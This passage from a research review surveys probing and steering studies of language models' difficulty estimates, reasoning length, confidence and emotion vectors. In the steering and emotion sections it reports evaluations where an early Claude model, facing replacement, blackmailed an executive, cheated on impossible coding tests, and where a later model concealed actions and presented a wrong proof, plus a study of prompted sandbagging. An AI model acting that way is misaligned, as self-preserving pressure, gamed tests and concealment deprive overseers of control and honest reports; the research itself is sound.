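Ranking the problems from their words alone matches human difficulty quite well, but the probes do better. The gap between human difficulty and the model's own success also remains when the problems are the same, so these are different quantities, and a probe can be good at predicting one and mediocre at predicting the other.

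Lugoloobi and colleagues also conclude that more reasoning makes a model's success harder to read from its activations, but the correlations may have fallen for another reason. GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts at each problem, so its success rate had just six possible values, and at high effort it solved most of the problems. Any method would struggle to rank so many problems tied near the top. The correlation for word-based predictions also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, which suggests that the highest achievable correlation fell, as it did in Garg's controlled task.

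The same caution applies to their other measure, whether the most common of five answers is correct. The average AUROC over three collections fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. On the largest of the three, MATH, it hardly changed (0.85 and 0.86). Much of the fall came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The model at high effort got 28 of them right, and an AUROC calculated from two failures means very little. But on AMC, with almost 3,000 test problems, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so part of the effect is probably real.

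GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find harder, even when it could solve them reliably, and this pattern became stronger at higher effort settings. A long answer was therefore a poor sign that the model would fail on a problem within its abilities.

Lugoloobi and Russell had earlier tracked the probes during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics and fitted new probes at every step. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7 percent to a peak of 76.2 percent at step 43 of 67. Probes for human difficulty held steady or improved, while probes for model-derived difficulty got worse by as much as half in early and middle layers. After the researchers removed the overall trend from probe performance and model accuracy, better probes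 for human difficulty still correlated with higher accuracy.

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a stable signal of human difficulty and overwrites a noisy one. However, they examined only one training run in this much detail, and the two kinds of difficulty score again came from different problems. The GSM8K scores also describe how other models once performed, so there is little reason to expect a model's difficulty signal to keep matching them as the model improves. Steering experiments can test whether changing the difficulty direction changes a model's answers.

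### Predicting success from the question alone

A model might also estimate its chance of success on questions that need no reasoning, such as trivia. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model produced any answer. Their direction was the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong.

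They fitted this direction on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on other collections without refitting. For comparison, they trained classifiers on sentence embeddings of the questions, which reflect what a question is about but don't use the answering model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Question embeddings |
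|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the embeddings did better than the direction for five of the six models. On new factual questions, the direction usually did better, so the activations contained information about whether the model would answer correctly that transferred more easily than the topic of the question. The models' stated confidence was usually a worse predictor, but on simple arithmetic the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction.

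Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. Those questions had the lowest scores, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction also captures confidence. But they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when fitting the direction, which partly explains the low scores. A simpler possibility is that the direction tracks familiarity. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

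Familiarity would also help explain why the direction fails on GSM8K, where a typical problem is about someone selling clips to her friends and success depends on the calculation. Other probes have predicted success on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.77 using a probe trained on GSM8K, and 0.72 using one trained on the harder MATH problems. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, the probe trained on MATH scored only 0.52 on GSM8K.

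Other work also finds that transfer depends on the model and the task. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on a Llama model kept 81 percent of its advantage over always guessing the most common outcome when it was tested on a different dataset. In the Gemma and Qwen models, transferred probes did worse on average than that guess. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes for a model's uncertainty lose much of their advantage on new datasets, and more on new tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a nonlinear probe transferred well between GSM8K and a collection of olympiad problems. This probe was designed to detect when a model should give up during its reasoning, so it could use the model's reasoning so far as well as the question.

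All these predictions assume that the model answers as well as it can. A study posted on a forum detected prompted underperformance with 90 to 96 percent accuracy in three small models, but its prompts explicitly instructed the models not to appear too capable. A probe that detects such an instruction may not detect underperformance that a model learned in training.

### How much is left to write

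Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested whether activations contain an estimate of how long the answer will be. If an answer has T tokens, the number remaining after token t is

r = T − t

Two linear probes, trained on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Olmo and Mistral families, estimate how many tokens remain in a response. The Completion Length Probe predicts the response's total length, T, from the last activation of the prompt, then subtracts one for each token generated. The Remaining Count Probe makes a new estimate from the activation at every token. Suppose the correct remaining counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A countdown that starts too high might give 9, 8, 7 and 6, an error of 5 each time. New estimates of 6, 3, 4 and 1 would be off by only 1 on average, even though they rise from 3 to 4 partway through.

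The datasets included five collections of ordinary questions and two artificial tasks, counting up and counting down, where the prompt fixes the length of the completion. The simplest baseline always guessed the median completion length. At the end of the prompt, the Completion Length Probe was more accurate than this baseline for every model and dataset tested. On Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, its average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median.

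They ran two further checks on that pair. A regression on the prompt's length and words reduced the error to 50.5 tokens, about half the improvement the probe achieved. They also had the model answer the same prompts ten times, and the answers to a single prompt varied so much in length that even a good guess would be off by about 35 tokens. By their calculation, the probe closes 69 percent of the gap between the median guess's error and this limit. If the text-only regression replaces the median guess as the baseline, as Garg's method would require, the share is only about half.

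During the answer, the Remaining Count Probe beat the median for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. So in most cases, activations in the middle of an answer add information to the estimate from the prompt. Shuffling the labels ruined the probe's predictions, but Merzouk and colleagues did not compare the probe with a predictor given only the text written so far. Such a predictor could use phrases like "so the total is", which signal that a solution is nearly over.

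Merzouk and colleagues found that the estimated remaining length rose at the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction. In Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens over 55 occurrences of "Wait", the largest average rise for any token, while it fell by 0.7 at comparable points elsewhere. This looks as if the model represents that more work is coming. But Merzouk and colleagues did not match the comparison points by word, and they point out that the probe may simply have learned a large weight for "Wait". Steering experiments are needed to test whether the length direction controls how long a model writes.

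### Reasoning length and human reaction times

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of tokens that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a problem with the time that people took on it. People tended to take longer on problems for which the model wrote more tokens. The correlation within a task averaged 0.57 across seven tasks, and the correlation between the task averages was 0.97.

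Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested whether an effort setting changes the relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and people's reaction times. They gave GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes, at low, medium and high effort. Within each task, they correlated the logarithms of the number of reasoning tokens and people's reaction times. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly changed with the setting. Across tasks, they were 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 for the three settings, although each is based on only six points.

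From this, Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens among problems, and that the setting imposes only an upper limit. They compare the model to a skilled person whose approach to a problem changes little with more time. They also cite earlier work in which models that had only imitated another model's reasoning matched people less well, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. This suggests that the type of training matters.

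The new experiment supports the conclusion less strongly because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. In arithmetic, they averaged almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort. Hu and Wang had warned that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if output length barely changed, but then treated that small change as a finding about the model. Their statistical tests of whether the correlations changed were inconclusive.

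Figures from Lugoloobi and colleagues cast doubt on an upper limit. At a fixed price per token, GPT-OSS-20B's answers to MATH problems cost ten times as much at high effort as at low effort. Its answers to the much easier GSM8K problems cost about five and a half times as much. The effort setting can evidently have a large effect even on fairly simple problems, so it may not have worked as intended in Hu and Wang's experiment.

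Even a large effect could leave the correlation unchanged. If high effort multiplies the length C of every answer by the same factor k, then

log(kC) = log k + log C

Multiplying every token count by the same factor adds the same amount to every logarithm, which doesn't affect a correlation. If a model writes 50, 100 and 400 tokens on three problems at low effort, and 500, 1,000 and 4,000 at high effort, its token counts match human times equally well at both settings. The correlations could therefore be stable whether the setting does nothing or increases all the model's working tenfold. They do suggest that the setting doesn't much change which problems get more tokens than others.

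Hu and Wang's more detailed comparison is better evidence that models write more when a problem is harder. They compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums with and without carrying or with two and three numbers, and the models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 cases. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern. A third number also gives a model more to write down, so some of the other differences may be weak evidence about difficulty.

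Critics had already questioned what such matches mean. Vankov and colleagues found that models wrote long answers to trivial sums and suggested that the models had learned to be verbose. Dujmović argued that two systems can show similar patterns of effort without working in similar ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour, not claiming that models and people use the same procedure.

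### Difficulty, success, length and effort

The studies measured different quantities, even where they describe their results in similar terms.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and Russell | How well people, or other models, did on a problem | Difficulty |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | People's results and the model's own | Difficulty for people; expected success |
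| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Whether the model's answer was right | Expected success, perhaps through familiarity |
| Merzouk and colleagues | Tokens still to come | Expected length |
| Hu and Wang | Tokens written and human reaction times | Actual length, without any measurement of activations |
| Hu and Franke | Preference for the intuitive or correct answer | Response to a described state |

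These quantities often go together, but not always. Counting to 300 takes a model many tokens, but it will almost certainly succeed. Giving the birth year of an obscure wrestler takes only a few tokens, but the model will probably get it wrong. A competition problem may be hard for people and take a model a long time, even though the model solves it on every attempt.

If effort is the use of resources, a model's nearest equivalent is the number of tokens it writes, and the probes for remaining length come closest to predicting that number. But they would assign the same effort to 300 tokens of counting as to 300 tokens of work on a proof. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the median guess on the counting tasks in 10 of 18 cases, which suggests that they partly detect length itself, whether or not the task requires reasoning.

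## Steering experiments on confidence, thinking time and emotion

A probe can predict how long a model's answer will be even if the model doesn't use an estimate of length. The activations might encode only that a problem is about geometry, for example, and geometry problems might tend to have long solutions. Steering can help show whether the model uses what the probe detects. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model reason for longer, something encoded in that direction affects the length. It can still be unclear what that is, because the direction may reflect any difference between the examples researchers used to find it.

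### Checks on a steering experiment

Any large enough change to the activations will alter what a model writes, so researchers compare the direction they are testing with random directions of the same length. Kwon's intent direction barely passed this check, since the most effective random direction changed the replies almost as much. Random directions can also be too weak a comparison, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 (1/√4,096) with any particular direction that affects the model's output. A fairer comparison uses random directions along which the activations naturally vary about as much as they do along the tested direction.

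Researchers also need to test a range of steering strengths. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and can blackmail the executive responsible, who is having an affair. Moderate steering with a direction for anger made blackmail more common. With stronger steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Researchers who tested only the stronger steering might have concluded that anger prevents blackmail.

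A third check is whether the steered model still writes coherently. Steering may damage the model so that it repeats one phrase until it reaches the output limit, which would look like longer reasoning in a token count. Reading a sample of outputs at each steering strength would catch this, as would measuring accuracy on ordinary questions.

Finally, steering should leave some outcomes unchanged. A direction that controls how long a model thinks shouldn't also lengthen the final answer, since that would suggest it controls wordiness in general. A direction that controls confidence should make the model say "yes" more often when asked whether its answer is right, and "no" more often when asked whether it is wrong.

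### Why removing one direction proves little

Instead of adding a direction, researchers often remove it. If ŵ is a direction of length 1, ablation replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Removing the component of h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) along the probe's direction, ŵ = (0, 0, 1), leaves (0.5, −1.2, 0). Researchers may conclude that the model needed the information their probe found if it then does worse at a task, and that it didn't if nothing changes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still present after the removal.

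Suppose y is 1 for a careful letter and 0 for a hasty one, and a model stores it twice, so that its activations are h = (y, y). If a probe uses the first number, setting that number to zero makes the probe fail, but a new probe trained on the altered activations, (0, y), can use the second number and make no errors. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first number, even though y can still be read from the second, and stays the same if they use the second, even when the task depends entirely on y.

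Jiang checked this in small networks, including transformers, trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd or even, combining permutations, and counting open brackets. The networks had four layers with 128 numbers each. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

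A better test is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then removes all of these directions together while the model runs, and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. For the first two tasks, this reversed the earlier result and showed that the networks did depend on the information. Removing a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9 percent. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random sets eliminated at most 4 percent.

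Even the improved test often reached its cap of 100 directions before the probes' accuracy fell to chance, and it covers only information that a linear probe can read. In one network, the probes did fall to chance after 23 directions, but the network still solved the task. Jiang also tested two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters. Erasure removed most of their accuracy at tracking odd and even, but it was complete in only 4 of 16 runs, because wider layers held the information more redundantly. Fully erasing "care" from a model with thousands of numbers per layer would probably be harder still.

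The best layer for reading a concept is a poor guide to the best layer for changing it. In the larger of these pretrained models, a probe for open brackets worked best at the last layer, but removing its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. Kwon instead found that steering worked best several layers after the one where the probe peaked.

### Directions that change how long a model thinks

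Reasoning models write their working between two markers and then give an answer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the activation at the opening marker, before the model has written any working. They tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty. Linear probes on this activation predicted the number of reasoning tokens, with correlations above 0.8 for a range of models.

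To find a direction for steering, they subtracted the average activation for the easiest problems from the average for each harder level:

rᵢ = μᵢ − μ₁, for levels i = 2 to 5

The four resulting directions had cosine similarities of about 0.99 and were longer for harder levels. Some of the similarity comes from the method, because all four subtract the same average. If the five averages had equal lengths and pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity would still be 0.5. The observed value is far higher, so harder problems seem to push the activations further along roughly one line.

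Sheng and colleagues then steered the models with the average of the four directions, multiplied by values from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative values shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while positive values lengthened the reasoning. The final answers stayed about the same length throughout. This makes the result more convincing, because a direction that simply made the models wordier should have lengthened the answers too.

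Longer reasoning sometimes helped. Average accuracy on three sets of math problems rose by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The biggest gain on any one set was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, which is fewer than two more correct answers out of 30. Stronger steering did not help further and could reduce accuracy.

The direction works at least partly by changing the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning. A modest interpretation is that the model has a steerable signal for when to stop. This signal would then control effort in the sense of resources used, since stopping later means generating more tokens. It doesn't follow that the model concentrates harder while generating them.

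In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) built their steering direction from a different contrast. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved MATH problems, its 100 shortest pieces of reasoning averaged about 260 tokens and tended to begin with "To" or "First", while its 100 longest averaged about 24,000 tokens and tended to begin with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the model to begin with "To" made its responses 5.4 times shorter across four benchmarks, and it kept 60 percent of its original accuracy.

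Lin and colleagues then collected a short and a long response to each of many questions and kept the opening part of the reasoning in each. For each pair, they subtracted the activation at the end of the long response's opening from the activation at the end of the short response's opening. Because both responses answered the same question, its topic and difficulty could not account for the difference. They reversed the sign of half the differences and used principal component analysis to find the line along which the differences varied most. This analysis usually begins by subtracting the average, which would have removed what the pairs had in common if the signs had not been reversed.

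Steering toward fast thinking produced brief, direct derivations, while steering toward slow thinking produced more checking and more changes of approach. At three increasing strengths of steering toward slow thinking, average accuracy across models and benchmarks rose by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points. Models steered toward fast thinking were 8 to 11 points more accurate than models that Lin and colleagues interrupted at a similar length and asked for an answer. So steering changes how the models work, as well as when they stop.

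The speed direction may shorten the reasoning by changing the style of the text. The openings that Lin and colleagues compared also differed in wording, and one word was enough to switch the model from thinking aloud to writing something like a textbook solution. A direction for "textbook solution" would shorten the reasoning and remove most of the second thoughts, since textbooks rarely include them. To separate speed from style, researchers could build the direction from short and long responses that begin with the same words.

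### A difficulty direction that did nothing

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tried to steer with problem difficulty and found no effect. They mainly studied the path that a model's activations take as it reasons, and defined its directness as the distance between its first and last points divided by the distance travelled. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north ends 5 units from its start after travelling 7, so its directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

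After correcting for length, Gjølbye and colleagues found that harder problems had more direct paths. Without the correction, harder problems seemed to have less direct paths, because they produce longer reasoning and long paths tend to be less direct. For competitive programming problems, the correction changed the median correlation between difficulty and directness in six reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41, while ordinary instruction-following models stayed near zero after the correction. The contrast between the two kinds of model was weaker in mathematics and almost vanished in logic puzzles.

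To test whether a readable difficulty signal caused this pattern, the researchers trained linear probes to predict difficulty scores based on the results of 32 models. They took a direction from the most successful probe and steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along it while the model reasoned about programming problems. They used nine steering strengths, from -3 to +3 standard deviations, and repeated the experiment with a random direction and with one at right angles to the difficulty direction.

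None of the three directions had a consistent effect on directness or length. Average reasoning length stayed within 5 percent, between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens. The three runs at dose zero, where steering changes nothing, averaged 39,279, 40,531 and 38,894 tokens, so noise alone produced a spread of about 1,600. For the difficulty direction, the averages spread over about 2,050 tokens across all nine doses, but the strongest negative and positive doses differed by only 452 tokens, or about 1 percent.

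The apparent contradiction with Sheng and colleagues, who changed the length of reasoning in the same model, may arise because the two directions came from different contrasts. Before training their probes, Gjølbye and colleagues statistically removed from both the activations and the difficulty scores whatever could be predicted from reasoning length. Sheng and colleagues left that component in.

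Removing length from a difficulty direction can change what steering along it does. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first rises with how much reasoning a problem will need, and the second rises with anything else that makes it hard. Hard problems average 3 higher than easy ones on the first number and 1 higher on the second. Subtracting the easy average from the hard average gives the direction (3, 1), which mostly reflects length. Removing length before subtracting gives (0, 1). If the first number controls how long the model reasons, steering along (3, 1) will change that length, but steering along (0, 1) will not.

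| Study | Contrast behind the direction | Effect of adding it | Narrowest interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Hard minus easy questions | Longer reasoning, answers of the same length | Expected length of reasoning |
| Lin and colleagues | Short minus long reasoning on the same question | Shorter, more direct reasoning | Style of reasoning |
| Gjølbye and colleagues | Difficulty after removing length | No more than the control directions | Difficulty apart from length |

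The null result is less convincing because steering along the control directions had no effect either, so the doses may have been too small to affect the model in any direction. Jiang warns that a probe trained on rescaled activations can point in a direction along which the original activations barely vary. Gjølbye and colleagues rescaled their activations and measured doses in standard deviations of the original activations along the probe's direction, so three standard deviations might have been a very small step. The null result would have been more convincing if the dose had been large enough for the random direction to have some effect.

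They also removed difficulty from the activations by repeated probing, the method Jiang prefers. On the programming problems, three rounds reduced the probe's R² from 0.215 to 0.012, but the correlation between difficulty and directness only changed from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This small change is not very surprising, because each activation in this model has 3,584 numbers, and removing a few directions usually leaves the distances between activations nearly unchanged.

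Together, the two studies suggest that the useful signal in Sheng and colleagues' direction was expected length. They give no reason to think that a model reasons for longer because it represents a problem as difficult in any sense beyond expected length. The model may represent the difficulty that Lugoloobi and Russell could read so accurately, but not use it to set the length of its reasoning.

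### An axis for being on the right track

A model might also extend its reasoning because it estimates that its present approach is unlikely to succeed. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B that tracks this likelihood of success. Such a signal would be similar to value in reinforcement learning, which is the reward a system can expect from its current situation onward.

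The researchers built their direction from a guessing game. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant must rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies only +1 or −1. At some point the assistant discovers the rule, and from then on it succeeds on the first attempt. The researchers took the first paragraph after the discovery and subtracted the average activation before the point where the assistant satisfies the rule from the average after it. For example, in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", they compared activations on the words after the dash with those on the words before it.

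The direction separated the words after success from the words before it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules that weren't used to build the direction. This shows that it isn't tied to dashes or any other single rule. However, the words after success always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracks position could also score well on new rules. Other tasks provide better evidence.

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and then asked whether it thought its answer was correct. The model's activations lay further along the axis when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no", and this reversed when it was asked whether its answer was incorrect. Position along the axis before the model replied also separated confident from unconfident cases, with an AUROC above 0.75. During the reasoning, this position fell sharply just before the model backtracked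 with a phrase such as "Wait".

Steering changed the same behaviours. When steered toward high value, the model more often said that a half-finished solution would succeed. It said "yes" less often when the question was inverted, so steering wasn't simply making it favour the word "yes". The model also backtracked less when steered toward high value and more when steered toward low value. On 225 programming problems, steering toward high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering toward low value led to longer ones with rambling comments about the model's own thought process.

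Jiang and colleagues interpret all this as confidence in the current direction of work. One of their results allows other interpretations, because the axis also responded to how code looks. They compared correct programs with damaged versions, which generally had lower readings. The difference was large when they shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and moderately large when they shortened every variable name to a single letter (0.69). Genuine bugs were harder to distinguish. A program with one-letter names works just as well as the original, so the axis seems to combine the chance of success with something like good presentation, perhaps because the two usually go together in published code.

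The value axis is closer to expected success than to effort. The two sides of the contrast in the guessing game differ in whether the assistant has met the rule, and the assistant does no extra work on either side. A measure of effort should be high whenever a model is working through something long, whether or not the work is going well. The value axis should be high for a long proof that is going smoothly and low for a short guess that has gone wrong. Steering toward low value did make the model write more, but this is more likely because doubt leads it to check its work, which takes more tokens.

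Later training can also attach value to things unrelated to success. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest reading in its list 21 percent of the time before training, which is close to chance, and 36 percent of the time afterward. When the researchers told some of these models to use the preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, which a reader could have mistaken for carelessness.

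### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied the same approach to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", the model wrote short stories about a character who feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.

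The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral text and found the directions p₁, p₂ and so on that accounted for half of the variation there. They removed those components from each emotion vector v:

v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

This removes the main differences among neutral texts, such as topic or format, but it can't remove a feature that varies mainly in emotional stories, such as whether a character is in danger.

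In one of their tests, a user says that they have taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and the researchers vary only the amount. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the reply. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more tablets. Here the "terrified" vector is more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, but only in later layers, after the model has combined the number with its context. A bag-of-words classifier would have almost no basis for telling these prompts apart, and the vector can't be reflecting fear on the user's part, since the user is delighted.

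The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between every pair, and converted the choices into Elo scores, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model as it read half of the activities, and kept the other half as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after the second.

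The researchers added each of 35 emotion vectors at the same strength. The vectors that had been most active for well-liked activities also raised preferences the most, with a correlation of 0.85. This is more persuasive than a comparison with random directions, because all 35 directions are meaningful and the researchers could predict their effects in advance. It doesn't show that the model wants bliss, because adding the "blissful" vector to the words "format data into tables" may make the activity itself seem more pleasant.

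### Emotions or situations

Emotion vectors also affected more serious behaviour. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22 percent of runs across a set of scenarios, and Anthropic reports that steering with "desperate" raised this rate while "calm" lowered it. Steering had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks with impossible requirements, where the model could write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and fell once a cheat had worked.

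Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers another interpretation. People use emotional words to describe situations, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also contain what their situations have in common, such as having few options left. The model may represent the situation and act as characters in it usually do. Steering with the "desperate" vector would then work because the vector partly overlaps with the direction for the situation.

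Peiris points out that steering with "desperate" made the model cheat more often while its writing stayed composed. Reducing "calm" also led to more cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that if desperation itself caused the cheating, the writing in the first case should have seemed desperate too. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since desperate people can also hide their desperation.

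Another of Peiris's examples comes from Anthropic's published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. As the model tried to prove something unprovable, its "desperate" reading rose, then fell when it settled on a trivial trick. Its "satisfied" reading rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris considers satisfaction over a wrong proof anomalous for an emotion. However, the episode fits either account, because emotions depend on what someone believes and people are often pleased with wrong proofs.

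Peiris proposes a sharper test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds directions without labels, but the assessment gives no emotion readings for them. If the emotion vectors were inactive while features for concealment were active, something other than the emotions must be driving that behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a separate doubt, arguing that the vectors change a model's output without the wider reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

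Peiris's objection is the more pressing one for anyone looking for effort or intention. A direction built from stories about hard-working characters would also encode deadlines, exams and late nights. If steering with it made a model write more, the experiment would not show whether the model had responded to effort or to deadlines.

### Signals about the current phrase

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the phrase the model is processing or about to write, rather than the model's overall mood. When Claude writes a story, the readings follow the character's emotions and may return to those of the assistant when the story ends. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading other people's frantic emails, and only later as it planned its own reply.

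Earlier text still matters. In one pair of prompts, a user says that their marriage has been going really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Late layers kept some of the difference throughout the description of the party, and it was pronounced just before the reply. Attention also lets the model track how someone feels without maintaining a constant signal. A single reading therefore means little until we know whose emotion it represents. In the customer's letter about her washing machine, a frustration signal at the words "the door seal leaks" could represent her frustration, while the same signal at the end of the prompt could represent frustration in the reply.

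Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differ from those expected in the reply. In all eight, the reading for the "loving" vector was higher just before the model's reply than at the end of the user's message. They suggest that the model prepares a caring response whatever the user expresses. More generally, emotion readings taken just before the reply correlated more strongly with the emotions in the reply (0.87) than readings from the user's message did (0.59).

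However, the eight messages include one about chest pains and one about honey that stayed edible for 3,000 years. A rise for both is poor evidence that the model has registered someone's need for care. It could reflect the assistant's usual warm manner, or a fixed difference between the two tokens, since the reading before the reply always comes from the same punctuation mark. Also, "loving" refers to affection, which is different from the care that even a blunt proofreader may take to get a text right.

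The assessment of Mythos Preview comes closer to that second sense. According to Peiris, steering with a "perfectionist" direction made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Negative emotion vectors such as "paranoia" had the same effect, so this behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model that stops to check its work is driven by something like conscientiousness or something like fear.

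## Whether deliberation comes from pretraining or from later training

Steering a finished model can show that a direction affects its behaviour, but not when the model acquired that direction. If models learn something about deliberation by predicting human writing, at least some of it should be present before anyone trains them to reason. Researchers test this by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training.

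Researchers run the same text through a base model and its post-trained successor. The successor started as a copy of the base model, so the two have the same layers, and their activations usually stay similar enough to compare. They can calculate a direction in each model and measure the angle between the two, or add one model's direction to the other's activations. If the base model already has the direction, post-training did not create the representation. If adding the direction changes only the successor's behaviour, post-training probably created a new use for it. Kwon used probes to detect a sender's intent in base checkpoints, which tests only for the representation and not for its use.

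### Steps that a reader can observe

Researchers can't directly observe a model weighing alternatives, so they look for signs of it in the reasoning the model writes. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and defined six kinds of step. Three concern deliberation: backtracking, where the model abandons its current approach and tries another; estimating uncertainty, where it states how sure it is; and testing examples, where it invents a case to check a hypothesis.

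GPT-4o then labelled sentences from five reasoning models and five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. DeepSeek had distilled the reasoning models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty, backtracked or tested examples. However, four of the five ordinary models had been instruction-trained, so this comparison doesn't show what pretraining alone produces.

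The researchers found a direction for each kind of step by averaging the activations over the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, and subtracting the average over all the reasoning. They chose the layer where they estimated that adding the direction would change the next-token predictions most, excluding early layers that mainly reflected particular tokens. When they steered three distilled models on 50 new tasks, adding a direction made the corresponding step more common, and subtracting it made the step less common.

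A step that looks like deliberation may not involve any. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that most reflections in reasoning models don't change the candidate answer and do little to improve accuracy. A model that writes "Wait, let me double-check" and then repeats its answer has not chosen between alternatives. Backtracking is defined as abandoning an approach, so it excludes this case, but a count of the word "wait" would include it.

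### A backtracking direction from the base model

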